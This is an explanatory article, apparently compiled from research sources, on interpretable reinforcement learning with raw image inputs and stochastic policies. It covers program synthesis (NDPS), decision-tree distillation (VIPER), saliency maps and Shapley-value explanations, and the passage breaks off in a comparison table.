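# Interpretable reinforcement learning with raw sensory input and stochastic policies

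## What makes an agent with raw inputs and random choices hard to interpret?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers have used it to play Go and Atari video games, control robots, and plan treatments for sepsis and diabetes. The strongest agents usually contain a neural network with thousands to millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a driving agent braked or what it would do on a road it has never driven. Interpretable reinforcement learning tries to give agents a decision rule that people can read. Related work tries to explain the decisions of agents whose rules people can't read.

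Most early work on readable rules assumed that the agent received named quantities, such as a car's speed, and always took the same action in the same situation. Many agents instead receive camera images or other raw sensor readings and draw their actions from a probability distribution. Raw images don't supply meaningful quantities for a readable rule to refer to. And when actions are drawn at random, the rule doesn't fully determine the single action that somebody wants explained.

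### The loop, the return and the policy

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the basic reinforcement learning loop with a system that doses insulin for people with Type 1 diabetes. At each time step, the agent observes the patient's state (glucose level, diet, exercise and weight) and chooses how much insulin to inject. It then receives a positive reward if blood sugar is in the healthy range and a negative one otherwise. The injection also partly determines the next state. Nobody shows the agent the correct dose, so it has to find good doses by trying them, and the effect of a bad one may appear only several steps later.

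For that reason the agent aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, and not at the next reward alone. Each later reward counts a little less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the size of the discounting effect. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. With γ = 0, the agent would value only the immediate reward.

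The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state holds all the information from the past that is relevant to what happens next.

Often the agent cannot see the whole state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by adding a set of observations and a probability Z(o|s) of receiving observation o when the true state is s. The agent sees only o. Murphy gives the example of a robot in a maze that sees a door. The same image could come from many places, and each place may call for a different action, a problem called state aliasing. An agent can reduce aliasing by remembering what it has seen, but computing exactly what the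 past implies about the true state is intractable in general.

The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to every action, π(a|s), read as "the probability of a, given s", and the agent draws from it. Take a car with an obstacle ahead:

- π(steer left | s) = 0.6
- π(steer right | s) = 0.3
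- π(brake | s) = 0.1

Over a thousand such encounters, the car steers left about 600 times, steers right about 300 times and brakes about 100 times. Determinisation, which replaces a stochastic policy with its most probable action, would make the car always steer left. This change may be harmless, but the original car rarely steers left many times in a row. Its chance of doing so at ten such obstacles is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

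### Why training produces random policies

An agent learns what an action is worth only by taking it, so some randomness during training is nearly unavoidable. In one large family of methods, the randomness can end when training does. Q-learning estimates the return of each action in each state. The agent takes occasional random actions during training to keep exploring, but the finished policy picks the action with the highest estimate.

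Policy-gradient methods build the randomness in. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks that end in a softmax, a function that exponentiates one score per action and divides by the total. Scores of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2 for left, right and brake give the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the example. The classic update rule, REINFORCE, moves the network's parameters θ in the direction

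∇θ log π(a|s; θ) · (R − b)

where a is the action the agent drew, R is the return that followed, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the return to expect from that state. Suppose the car happens to steer right and the return beats the baseline by 2. If the three scores are themselves the parameters and the step size is 0.1, the score for right goes up by 0.14, left loses 0.12 and brake loses 0.02. The probability of steering right rises from 0.30 to about 0.35. Training consists of a great many such nudges, and they work because probabilities can move by small amounts. A hard choice between left and right could only flip.

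On their own, the nudges tend to concentrate the probability on one action, sometimes before the agent has tried the others enough. The usual remedy is an entropy bonus. Entropy, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 for a deterministic policy, 1.10 for three equally likely actions and 0.90 for the car's policy. Mnih and colleagues added a multiple of H to the quantity the agent maximises and found that this improved exploration by discouraging early convergence to poor deterministic policies. They trace the idea to work from 1991. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the bonus as a typical part of that algorithm.

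An action probability in a trained policy is hard to interpret because different causes can produce the same number. If an agent steers right with probability 0.3, right may be nearly as good as left, the agent may have met too few obstacles to tell which is better, or the entropy bonus may be keeping the probability up. Acting randomly can also be the best policy available, for instance under state aliasing, where different states look the same to the agent.

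### Named sensors and unnamed pixels

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) presents readable controllers for a simulated racing car. The car supplies readings from 29 named sensors, and one of the rules for acceleration uses only two of them: the engine's RPM and TrackPos, the car's position relative to the axis of the track. Someone who has never seen the program can understand what it means for TrackPos to be near zero, so much of the rule's readability comes from its symbolic input.

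The deep Q-network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) takes 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers as input for each decision. An Atari game produces frames of 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours. The researchers converted the frames to grey, shrank them and cropped them to 84 × 84, then stacked the last four, because a single frame cannot show which way a ball is moving.

A person can understand a rule over raw pixel values and still learn nothing about how the agent plays. An example is the rule "if pixel 3,041 is above 0.4, move left", where brightness runs from 0 to 1. Counting along the rows, pixel 3,041 is the 17th pixel in the 37th row of the first frame. The rule is short and easy to apply, but the pixel may be bright because a ball, an enemy or a piece of wall is there. If the scene scrolls sideways by one pixel, the rule tests a different spot in the scene.

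Rudin and colleagues make the same distinction between tabular data, where each variable is meaningful (age, number of past strokes), and raw data, where a single pixel or sound sample is useless on its own. They add that the usual way to make a model readable, using as few variables as possible, does not work for raw data. For example, using only five pixels would not make an image classifier interpretable.

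Compressing the image first does not cure this. *ReShap* (2026) prints policies for two games in the same form, a weighted sum for each action. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, one of the sums is

0.137 + 3.54x + 6.66y − 3.27vₓ + 37.1v_y − 4.07θ − 3.52ω + 6.20c_L + 4.52c_R

with position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn and the contact of each leg with the ground as its variables. The weight on vertical velocity, 37.1, dwarfs the rest, and a reader can ask whether that is sensible for a landing craft. For the Atari game Road Runner, the sums run over x₁, x₂ and so on. In two of them x₁₃ has weights of −11.5 and −11.9, while x₁₅ has −0.899 in one and +1.33 in the other. So a larger x₁₅ shifts the balance between those two actions. What is x₁₅?

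Features like these typically come from another network. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a convolutional network, the standard type for images, reduces the four 84 × 84 frames to 16 numbers before the researchers fit a readable policy to them. Sixteen is a manageable count, smaller than the racing car's 29, but nobody has tied the 16 numbers to anything in the game. Tying a symbol to the sensor data that make it true is called grounding, and symbolic input is already grounded.

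### Reading a policy and explaining one

Machine learning researchers have long used the word "interpretable" loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers claimed the property without defining it, and separated two ideas that still organise the subject. One is transparency, which means that a person can follow how the model works. The other is post-hoc explanation, an account produced afterwards for a model that may itself stay opaque. A small decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions to choose an action, is an interpretable policy. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that a network's output is most sensitive to, is a post-hoc explanation.

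Distillation, in which a simpler policy learns to imitate a complex one, can produce either an interpretable policy or a post-hoc explanation. If engineers replace a car's neural network with a decision tree that imitates it, they can read the tree to see what the car will do. If the network keeps driving, the tree is only a theory about the network. Researchers don't apply this distinction consistently. Rudin and colleagues describe the programs of Verma and colleagues as post-hoc approximations, even though those programs imitate a network but control the car themselves.

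Lipton also split transparency into parts, two of which are important here. A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton notes that decomposability rules out models with anonymous features. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) applies both tests to policies: a decision tree is simulatable if it is small enough, and decomposable if its inputs are interpretable.

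By these definitions, a three-question tree over pixels is simulatable but not decomposable, which is the problem with the rule about pixel 3,041. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) instead requires a simulatable model to be decomposable too, so the pixel tree would fail both tests. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) is closer to Lipton and requires only that a human can inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output. Keeping the properties separate seems more useful for agents with raw input, because a method can easily produce a short formula in which no term has a meaning.

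Stochastic policies also make the definition of simulatability harder to apply. Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, where a model maps an input to a prediction, and expressly set reinforcement learning aside. Given a readable stochastic policy, a person can work out that the car steers left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.3, but not which way it will steer this time. The sensible reading is that they should be able to reproduce the probabilities. An explanation of why the car turned right then consists of the reasons the probability of turning right was 0.3 and a random draw, which has no further reason.

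The main concern with post-hoc explanations is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what determines the agent's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written justifications to produce one for each of a model's decisions. The generator may become very good at writing convincing justifications, but nothing in its training makes them match what the model computed.

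COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica could not inspect it, so they built an approximation, found that race mattered in the approximation, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues call that inference faulty because a variable can be important in an approximation without being important in the original. They add that the score's actual dependence on race remains unclear. Someone who uses a decision tree to explain the driving network it imitates could easily make the same mistake.

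### Where the question comes from

Verma and colleagues described both gaps in the closing paragraph of their 2018 paper. All their experiments used symbolic inputs, and they called perceptual inputs "a natural next step" that might raise new algorithmic problems. They had also considered only deterministic policies, though these had a memory of past observations, and left stochastic policies as a future goal.

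Three years later, Rudin and colleagues made interpretable reinforcement learning the last of their ten grand challenges for interpretable machine learning. They knew of no general method for deep reinforcement learning that was both interpretable and high-performing. They observed that the approach of Verma and colleagues works "for deterministic policies and symbolic domains only", and would fail on raw images without an extra component to extract logical relations. They suggested no similar fix for the restriction to deterministic policies, but interpretable policies need not be deterministic, since the same chapter mentions policy trees whose leaves hold a probability distribution over actions. Their open questions include what constraints would yield an accurate interpretable policy, when an interpretable policy exists that is as good as the black box, and whether one can simplify or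 interpret the state space itself.

The field has grown a good deal since then. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. It counts 176 works that address the policy as a whole, 90 that address a single action and only 13 that address a sequence of actions. Testing has lagged behind the development of new methods. Of the 238 papers that fall squarely within the field, 55 include a user study and 55 compare their explanations with those of another method. The survey sorts methods by what they explain and how they do so. It does not sort them by the kind of input or the randomness of the policy, so a reader has to check each method to see how much progress has been made on either problem.

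## What does an interpretable policy look like when its inputs are already symbols?

In 2018, two groups published methods for turning a trained neural network into a policy that people can read. Both methods take named quantities as inputs and use distillation, in which a readable student policy learns to imitate the network, known as the oracle. Verma and colleagues produced short programs that drive a simulated racing car. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama produced decision trees that play Pong and balance a pole on a cart (*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*). The best of these policies fit on a few lines, score nearly as well as the network, and are simple enough for a computer to prove properties of them. These policies set the standard for methods that deal with images or random actions.

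### A language and a sketch

A program in the racing language receives the history of every sensor. The expression peek(h, −1) returns the latest reading of sensor h, peek(h, −2) returns the one before, and fold(+, h) sums recent readings (the last five in the racing experiments). The rest of the language consists of constants, arithmetic, comparisons and if-then-else.

Even this small language allows far too many programs to search, so the researchers also write a sketch, a grammar that restricts what the program may look like. The racing sketch uses PID control, a standard engineering technique for holding a quantity at a target. A PID controller adds three terms. The proportional term depends on the current error (target minus reading), the integral term on the sum of recent errors, and the derivative term on how fast the reading is changing. The sketch allows programs that switch between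 such controllers. It leaves open which sensors the controllers read, when to switch, and most of the numerical values.

Much of the readability therefore comes from people who already had a good idea of how to control a car.

### Searching with a neural oracle

Searching directly for the program with the highest reward works badly, because a small change to a program can turn a finished lap into a crash. Neurally directed program search (NDPS), the method of Verma and colleagues, mostly searches for a program that acts like the network. The distance between a program e and the network e_N is

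d = Σ ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖

summed over a set H of sensor histories. The search has five steps:

1. Drive a lap with the trained network and store the histories in H.
2. Generate a pool of programs that imitate the network on H, drive with each, and keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, compute what the network would have done at each point, and add these cases to H.
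4. List templates, which are programs of similar structure with the numbers left blank. Tune the numbers and keep the program closest to the network.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 is there because a good network doesn't steer into walls, so its own laps contain no examples of how to recover when a wall is close. A program that imitates the network slightly wrong will drift close to walls and need those examples.

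Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) had analysed this problem for imitation in general in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A student that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes. With ε = 1% and T = 100, that is 100 mistakes, one for every step.

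Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student acts, the expert labels the situations the student reached, and the student retrains on all the data so far. The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error on situations the students reached and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly and u is 1, the bound in the example falls from 100 to about 1.

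### Reading the acceleration program

Here is the acceleration program that NDPS found on a track called Aalborg, in ordinary notation:

```
if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then 3.97·(0.44 − RPM) + 0.01·Σ(0.44 − RPM) + 48.79·(previous RPM − RPM)
else 3.97·(0.40 − RPM) + 0.01·Σ(0.40 − RPM) + 48.79·(previous RPM − RPM)
```

The first line checks whether the car is on the axis of the track. TrackPos runs from −1 to 1, so the car has to be almost exactly in the middle. If it is, the second line holds the engine speed near 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise the third line holds it near 0.40.

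If the engine speed has been steady at 0.42, the output is about 0.08 when the car is centred and −0.08 when it isn't. But if the speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last term alone is −0.49, which is much larger in size than the 0.16 difference between the two branches. In practice, much of what the program does is resist sudden changes in engine speed.

The program uses only RPM and TrackPos, so a reader can be certain that the other 27 sensors don't affect acceleration. The steering program from the same track is a single PID controller that uses only TrackPos and aims for 0. Neither program has any information about the road ahead, so the car can't slow down for a bend until the bend has started to push it off the middle of the track. This would be harder to learn from the network, which has three layers of 600 units each and some smaller ones.

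### How well the programs drive

The programs are slower than the network. On CG-Speedway-1, the easier of the two training tracks, the network averages 54 seconds a lap and the program 62. On Aalborg the network takes 1:50 and the program 2:39, about 45% longer.

The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. Without the sketch, or without the program's own trajectories, twelve hours of search found no program that could complete the race on either track. Without the network, the search found a slow program for the Speedway (2:07) and none for Aalborg. Removing if-then-else made almost no difference on the Speedway and made the program about six seconds slower on Aalborg, so the condition on the program's first line, though easy to understand, contributes fairly little.

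The program also steers more smoothly, with a standard deviation of 0.13 on the Speedway against 0.60 for the network. It also drives further when sensors fail. The researchers blocked RPM and TrackPos, the two sensors the program depends on, with a probability of 50%. On the Speedway, the network crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976. On Aalborg, the network crashed after 71 metres and the program after 1,477.

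The most striking result was that the program finished all four new tracks, while the network crashed on every one. The program may have done better because it was a program, or because it drove slowly. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) trained new networks with a reward that gave half as much weight to speed along the track. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete the Speedway and 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg, but most of those that did could also drive on the new tracks.

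| Track | Network, 2018 | Program, 2018 | Cautious networks, Rajabpour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54 | 1:02 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 (new) | crashed at 1,608 m | 1:41 | 1:48, 76% finished |
| E-Road (new) | crashed at 1,902 m | 1:52 | 1:54, 69% finished |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:50 | 2:39 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 (new) | crashed at 1,688 m | 3:17 | 3:13, all finished |
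| Ruudskogen (new) | crashed at 3,232 m | 3:20 | 2:46, all finished |

The cautious networks trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on all three of their tracks. So slow driving explains much of the 2018 result, and good transfer is only weak evidence that writing a policy as a program helps.

Distillation also passes on the teacher's failures. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the racing experiments with 25 random seeds on each of five tracks. The NDPS programs crashed exactly as often as the networks they imitated, from 24% of seeds on the G-Track to 92% on Alpine 2. The paper's own method, PROPEL, repeatedly adds a small neural correction to the program, improves the combination by policy gradients, and distils the result into a new program. Starting from a simple hand-written controller, PROPEL's programs crashed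 in 4% to 16% of seeds.

The advantage of a program that is hardest to dispute is that its behavior can be formally verified. For the 2018 acceleration program, an automatic solver proved that if the last six RPM readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. It also proved that the command always stays between −54.53 and 53.03, but this bound is of little use because the simulator clips commands to a narrower range. The neural network was too large for the verification tools of the time.

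### VIPER: imitating where mistakes are expensive

Bastani and colleagues used DAgger to train decision trees and found that the trees came out much larger than necessary. DAgger treats every disagreement with the oracle as equally bad, so the tree spends many of its branches on situations where the choice hardly matters. VIPER, their algorithm, changes this:

1. The oracle plays, and the algorithm records each state with the oracle's action.
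2. Each state gets the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then following the oracle, and V(s) is the return from following the oracle straight away. The weight is the cost of the worst possible mistake.
3. The algorithm draws a new dataset from the recorded states, in proportion to their weights.
4. CART, a standard tree-building algorithm, fits a tree. At each branch it picks the input and the threshold that best separate the oracle's actions.
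5. The new tree plays, the oracle labels the states it reaches, and these join the data. After many rounds, the algorithm returns the best tree.

Suppose a car's best and worst actions have expected returns of 10 and 9.8 on an empty road, and 10 and 0 in front of an obstacle. The weights are 0.2 and 10, so the obstacle state appears fifty times as often in the tree's training data.

Counting how often a policy disagrees with the oracle can be badly misleading. In a small example the researchers constructed, a policy that always moves left differs from the oracle in only one state but earns no reward, while one that always moves right differs almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum.

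For Pong, VIPER found a tree with 769 nodes that got the perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Three nodes were enough to balance the pole, with one node asking a question and the other two giving the actions.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deep trees are not simulatable, because people can't do the computations themselves. That seems too strong for a single action, since the trees in the Pong comparison were at most 16 levels deep and anyone can make 16 comparisons. It seems right for the policy as a whole, since a tree can have 769 nodes, and VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757.

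VIPER's main purpose is to produce trees that a computer can check. In a simplified Pong where the player faces a wall, a solver checked a 31-node tree that had played perfectly in tests and found a case where the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The researchers located the region where the tree chose badly, added one node at the top, and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

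### Which steps break on images

Data collection still works when the oracle plays from pixels, and the weights don't depend on the form of the input. VIPER's oracle for Pong was a deep Q-network that played from pixels, while the tree received seven quantities extracted from the images, such as the ball's position and velocity. Problems arise when the student itself has to use pixels.

The template search becomes impractical when the inputs are pixels. With 29 sensors, there are 841 ways to fill two sensor slots in a template. With the 28,224 pixel values of the Atari network, there are about 797 million, and each version still needs its parameters tuned. The sketch also stops making sense, because a PID controller holds a quantity at a target, and holding a pixel's brightness at a fixed value is not a useful goal.

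CART can run on thousands of inputs, but its splits are axis-aligned, meaning each compares a single input with a threshold. Whether the ball is above the paddle depends on many pixels together, so a tree would have to check for the ball one location at a time. The problem is milder with named coordinates, but no single split can test whether the ball's height exceeds the paddle's, so the tree has to approximate the comparison with a staircase of splits. This is probably one reason Pong takes 769 nodes. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) directly tests how much the vocabulary matters by fitting the same tree-building algorithms to a key-and-door puzzle twice, once with positions relative to the agent and once with absolute coordinates.

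Even if a decision tree over pixels played well, its thresholds would be as hard to interpret as the one in the rule about pixel 3,041.

### Which steps break on stochastic policies

NDPS measures a distance between single actions, and the racing oracle was deterministic, so it always gave one action to compare with. The earlier car instead steers left with probability 0.6, steers right with 0.3 and brakes with 0.1. Suppose full left is −1, full right is +1 and no steering is 0. If the program has to give one steering value, −1 has the smallest average distance from the oracle's sampled actions, so the program always turns left and never right. With squared distances, the best value would be the average, −0.3, a gentle left turn that could take the car straight into the obstacle.

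VIPER has a similar problem because it labels each state with a single action. If the labels are sampled from the oracle, a leaf might collect 600 lefts, 300 rights and 100 brakes, and an ordinary tree would then always output "left". The counts could serve as probabilities, and some later trees keep probabilities in their leaves, but VIPER's trees are deterministic.

Sometimes this does no harm. The oracle for the moving cart and pole was stochastic, and VIPER's deterministic tree still got a perfect score.

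VIPER computes its weights from Q-values, which policy-gradient methods typically don't produce. Bastani and colleagues substitute log π(a|s), which makes the weight for the car log 0.6 − log 0.1, or about 1.8. This weight measures how unevenly the oracle spreads its probability across actions. It reflects how harmful a mistake would be only to the extent that the oracle gives harmful actions a low probability, and an entropy bonus or too little training can distort those probabilities.

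*From Black Box to Executable Logic* instead weights each state by the gap between its two highest action scores, which has a flaw of its own. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle equally well by going left or right, but will crash if it goes straight. The top two scores are equal, so the state gets zero weight, even though a mistake there would be disastrous. VIPER's original formula would give it a high weight.

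### What distillation has changed since 2025

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison so far in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled about 40,000 policies: linear rules, ordinary trees, oblique trees (whose splits can combine several inputs) and small neural networks. To compare these different types, they wrote each policy as plain sequential Python and measured its size and the time it took to choose an action. Size stands in for how hard it would be for a person to read the whole policy, and time for how hard it would be to work out one action.

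No type of policy was best on every task. Trees tended to do better on Atari games, and small networks on simple control tasks. DAgger clearly beat plain imitation on the control and robot tasks. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. Fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none of the policies tested solved Seaquest, which has 180. The Atari inputs were lists of objects and their properties, which the researchers had substituted for the pixels before distillation began.

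In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) address part of the problem of single labels. Their student computes one weighted sum per action and turns the sums into probabilities with a softmax. Training reduces the squared differences between the student's and the expert's action probabilities. If the car's expert has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the student has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the squared differences add up to 0.02. A second term rewards the student for choosing actions with a high advantage, which is how much better an action is than the expert's average in that state. The two terms can conflict, since the second is largest when all the probability is on the best action.

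Unlike DAgger and VIPER, this method needs only a fixed set of recordings, and as few as three to ten runs of the expert were enough in the control tasks. In a trading task, the student's weights showed that it had learned a simple rule of buying when the best offers to buy had more volume than the best offers to sell, and selling short in the opposite case. The inputs in every task were named features. The experts were also of a kind that normally picks the action with the highest estimated value, so the experiments provide little evidence about experts for which randomness is important.

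Large trees remain a problem. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distil networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, then remove rarely used branches and check the reward after each round. All their tasks had named inputs. In one version of the lunar landing task, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned about 90% of the network's reward, and a pruned tree with 32 leaves earned 78%. On harder tasks, the trees lost reward even before pruning. For a simulated running robot, the network scored 8,898 and the full tree 5,023.

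Language models have begun to take over writing the sketch. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), a language model writes the structure of a controller and a numerical search tunes its constants. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) uses a similar method, where a coding agent proposes the overall structure and an exhaustive search fills in the gaps. Tested on 14 games, the combination did better than either part alone, and the search alone beat the coding agent alone while running on a laptop.

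## Can highlighting parts of the image explain what the agent does?

Decision trees and programs need named inputs, which pixels don't provide. An alternative is to keep the pixel-based network and draw a saliency map, usually a coloured overlay on the game screen, that marks the parts of the image the network's output depends on.

### Gradients and blurs

The simplest maps use gradients. If f is an output of the network, such as the score of one action, the saliency of pixel i in image x is

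∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

which is how fast the output changes as the pixel gets brighter. If an increase of 0.01 in brightness raises the score for steering left by 0.02, the gradient is 2. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the pixels, so these maps are cheap.

For a stochastic policy, the output can be log π(a|x), the log probability of action a given image x. REINFORCE also uses the gradient of this quantity, but takes it with respect to the network's parameters instead of the pixels. Each map must be labeled with its action because probabilities add up to 1, so a pixel that makes steering left more likely makes some other action less likely. Averaging the gradients over all actions, weighted by their probabilities, gives zero for every pixel. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) uses such maps to compare two network designs on the shooting game Starpilot.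 The maps of one design, Impala, stayed diffuse even when the agent received more detailed images.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to interpret. Their diagnosis was that the gradient points towards whatever change in the pixels affects the output most, and that change rarely looks like anything that could happen in the game. They blurred one small region at a time instead:

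I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen location and fades to 0 around it, so only that region becomes blurry. If the ball is there, its pixels spread out and its position becomes less certain. The saliency of the location is

S = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

where z is the list of action scores before the softmax. A second map uses ½(V(I) − V(I′))², where V is the network's estimate of the return. The researchers tested only every fifth pixel in each direction, which reduces the work for an 80 × 80 frame from 6,400 blurs to 256.

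Measuring importance by changes in scores can mislead when the policy is stochastic, because scores can change without changing the probabilities. In the car example, the scores for left, right and brake are 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2. If blurring the obstacle lowers the score for left to 1.0, S is 0.5 and the probability of steering left falls from 0.60 to 0.36. If blurring a cloud raises all three scores by 1, S is 1.5, but no probability changes, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The cloud would look three times as important as the obstacle. Greydanus and colleagues used scores because the maps came out sharper, which seems a poor reason if the goal is to explain the probabilities.

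Their agents also had a memory, but the method blurs only the current frame. An agent may remember where the ball was a moment ago, so a dark region on the map means the current frame adds little information there, not that the agent ignores the object. When the researchers shrank the values in memory by 1%, the policies for Pong and Breakout changed most just before the ball hit the paddle. They cautioned that the policies might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

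The best evidence for blur saliency comes from agents that the researchers deliberately trained to cheat. They encoded a strong player's most likely action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame and trained new agents to predict that player's actions. Control agents got random hints. All the agents scored at or above human level, and nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them, because the hint pixels lit up for the cheating agents. So blur saliency can find a feature that is known to matter, at least when the feature is in a fixed place and reveals the answer.

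### Objects, attention and learned masks

A pixel map leaves the viewer to decide which object a bright patch belongs to. Object saliency, which Iyer and colleagues introduced in 2018, assigns a number to each object. The program searches the frame for small template pictures of, say, a ghost. It then paints over the ghost in the background colour and measures

Q(s, a) − Q(s without the ghost, a)

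If the expected return of moving left is 5 with the ghost and 8 without it, the ghost's saliency is −3. The negative sign means that the ghost makes this action less attractive. The squared formula for blurs loses this information. But somebody has to supply the templates, and the method can't reveal that an agent relies on something nobody thought to include, such as hint pixels.

Other researchers build attention into the agent. The network computes a weight αᵢ for each region of the image, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum Σ αᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is a list of numbers describing region i. The map of weights is therefore part of the calculation that produces the action. A region with zero weight adds nothing to the sum, but a region with a large weight may still have little effect because later layers can discard its contribution. Each vᵢ can also contain information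 from neighbouring regions, so the map shows only approximately where in the image the information came from.

Built-in attention is no help with an agent that somebody has already trained. For that case, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to produce a mask m(s), which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. They multiply the frame by the mask and ask for two things:

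- π(m(s) ⊙ s) ≈ π(s), so the agent acts as before.
- ‖m(s)‖₁, the sum of the mask's values, is as small as possible.

A mask of all ones would satisfy the first condition perfectly, and a mask of all zeros would satisfy the second, so training looks for the smallest part of the image that still produces the same behaviour. The researchers first train the agent with reinforcement learning in the usual way. They then freeze the agent, reuse its image-processing layers, and train only the layers that draw the mask. The agent's own actions serve as the targets, so nobody has to label the images. In Atari games and a driving simulator, the masks were sharp enough to follow the outlines of objects.

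Multiplying the image by the mask doesn't change black pixels, though, if black has the value 0. The gap that a Breakout player makes in the wall is black, so a mask could leave out the gap and keep only the bricks around it, even if the agent was aiming for the gap. For a stochastic policy, the first condition also has to compare the probabilities of all actions. A mask that only preserves the most likely action could remove whatever gives another action a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.01.

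### Dividing a probability among features

Hiding one feature at a time can miss features that duplicate each other. If a ball has a shadow, an agent may be able to locate the ball from either one, so hiding only one of them changes little and both appear unimportant. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by considering every combination of features.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the idea with a parliament in which three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can do so alone. If the parties join a coalition one by one, each party turns defeat into victory in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. For feature i among n features, the value is

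φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over all sets C of other features, and v(C) is the quantity to explain when only the features in C are known. The values of all the features add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.

Suppose the car steers right with probability 0.10 averaged over all its driving and 0.30 in the present situation. The probability is 0.26 given only the obstacle's position and 0.10 given only the speed.

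- Obstacle: ½[(0.26 − 0.10) + (0.30 − 0.10)] = 0.18
- Speed: ½[(0.10 − 0.10) + (0.30 − 0.26)] = 0.02

Together they account for the rise of 0.20. Explaining only the most probable action would leave this out, since the car's most probable action is to steer left.

### Probability, return or predicted return?

A Shapley value depends on which quantity it divides up. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three: the probability of an action, the agent's true expected return, and an estimate of that return. Their example is a car that reads road signs. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. Both roads from the first junction lead to the destination and are equally long. A wrong turn at the second junction takes the car off the map. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for arriving.

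| Quantity | First junction: all known / nothing known | Credit for arrow and for distance | Second junction: all known / nothing known | Credit for arrow and for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 1 / 0.5 | +0.25 each | 1 / 0.5 | +0.25 each |
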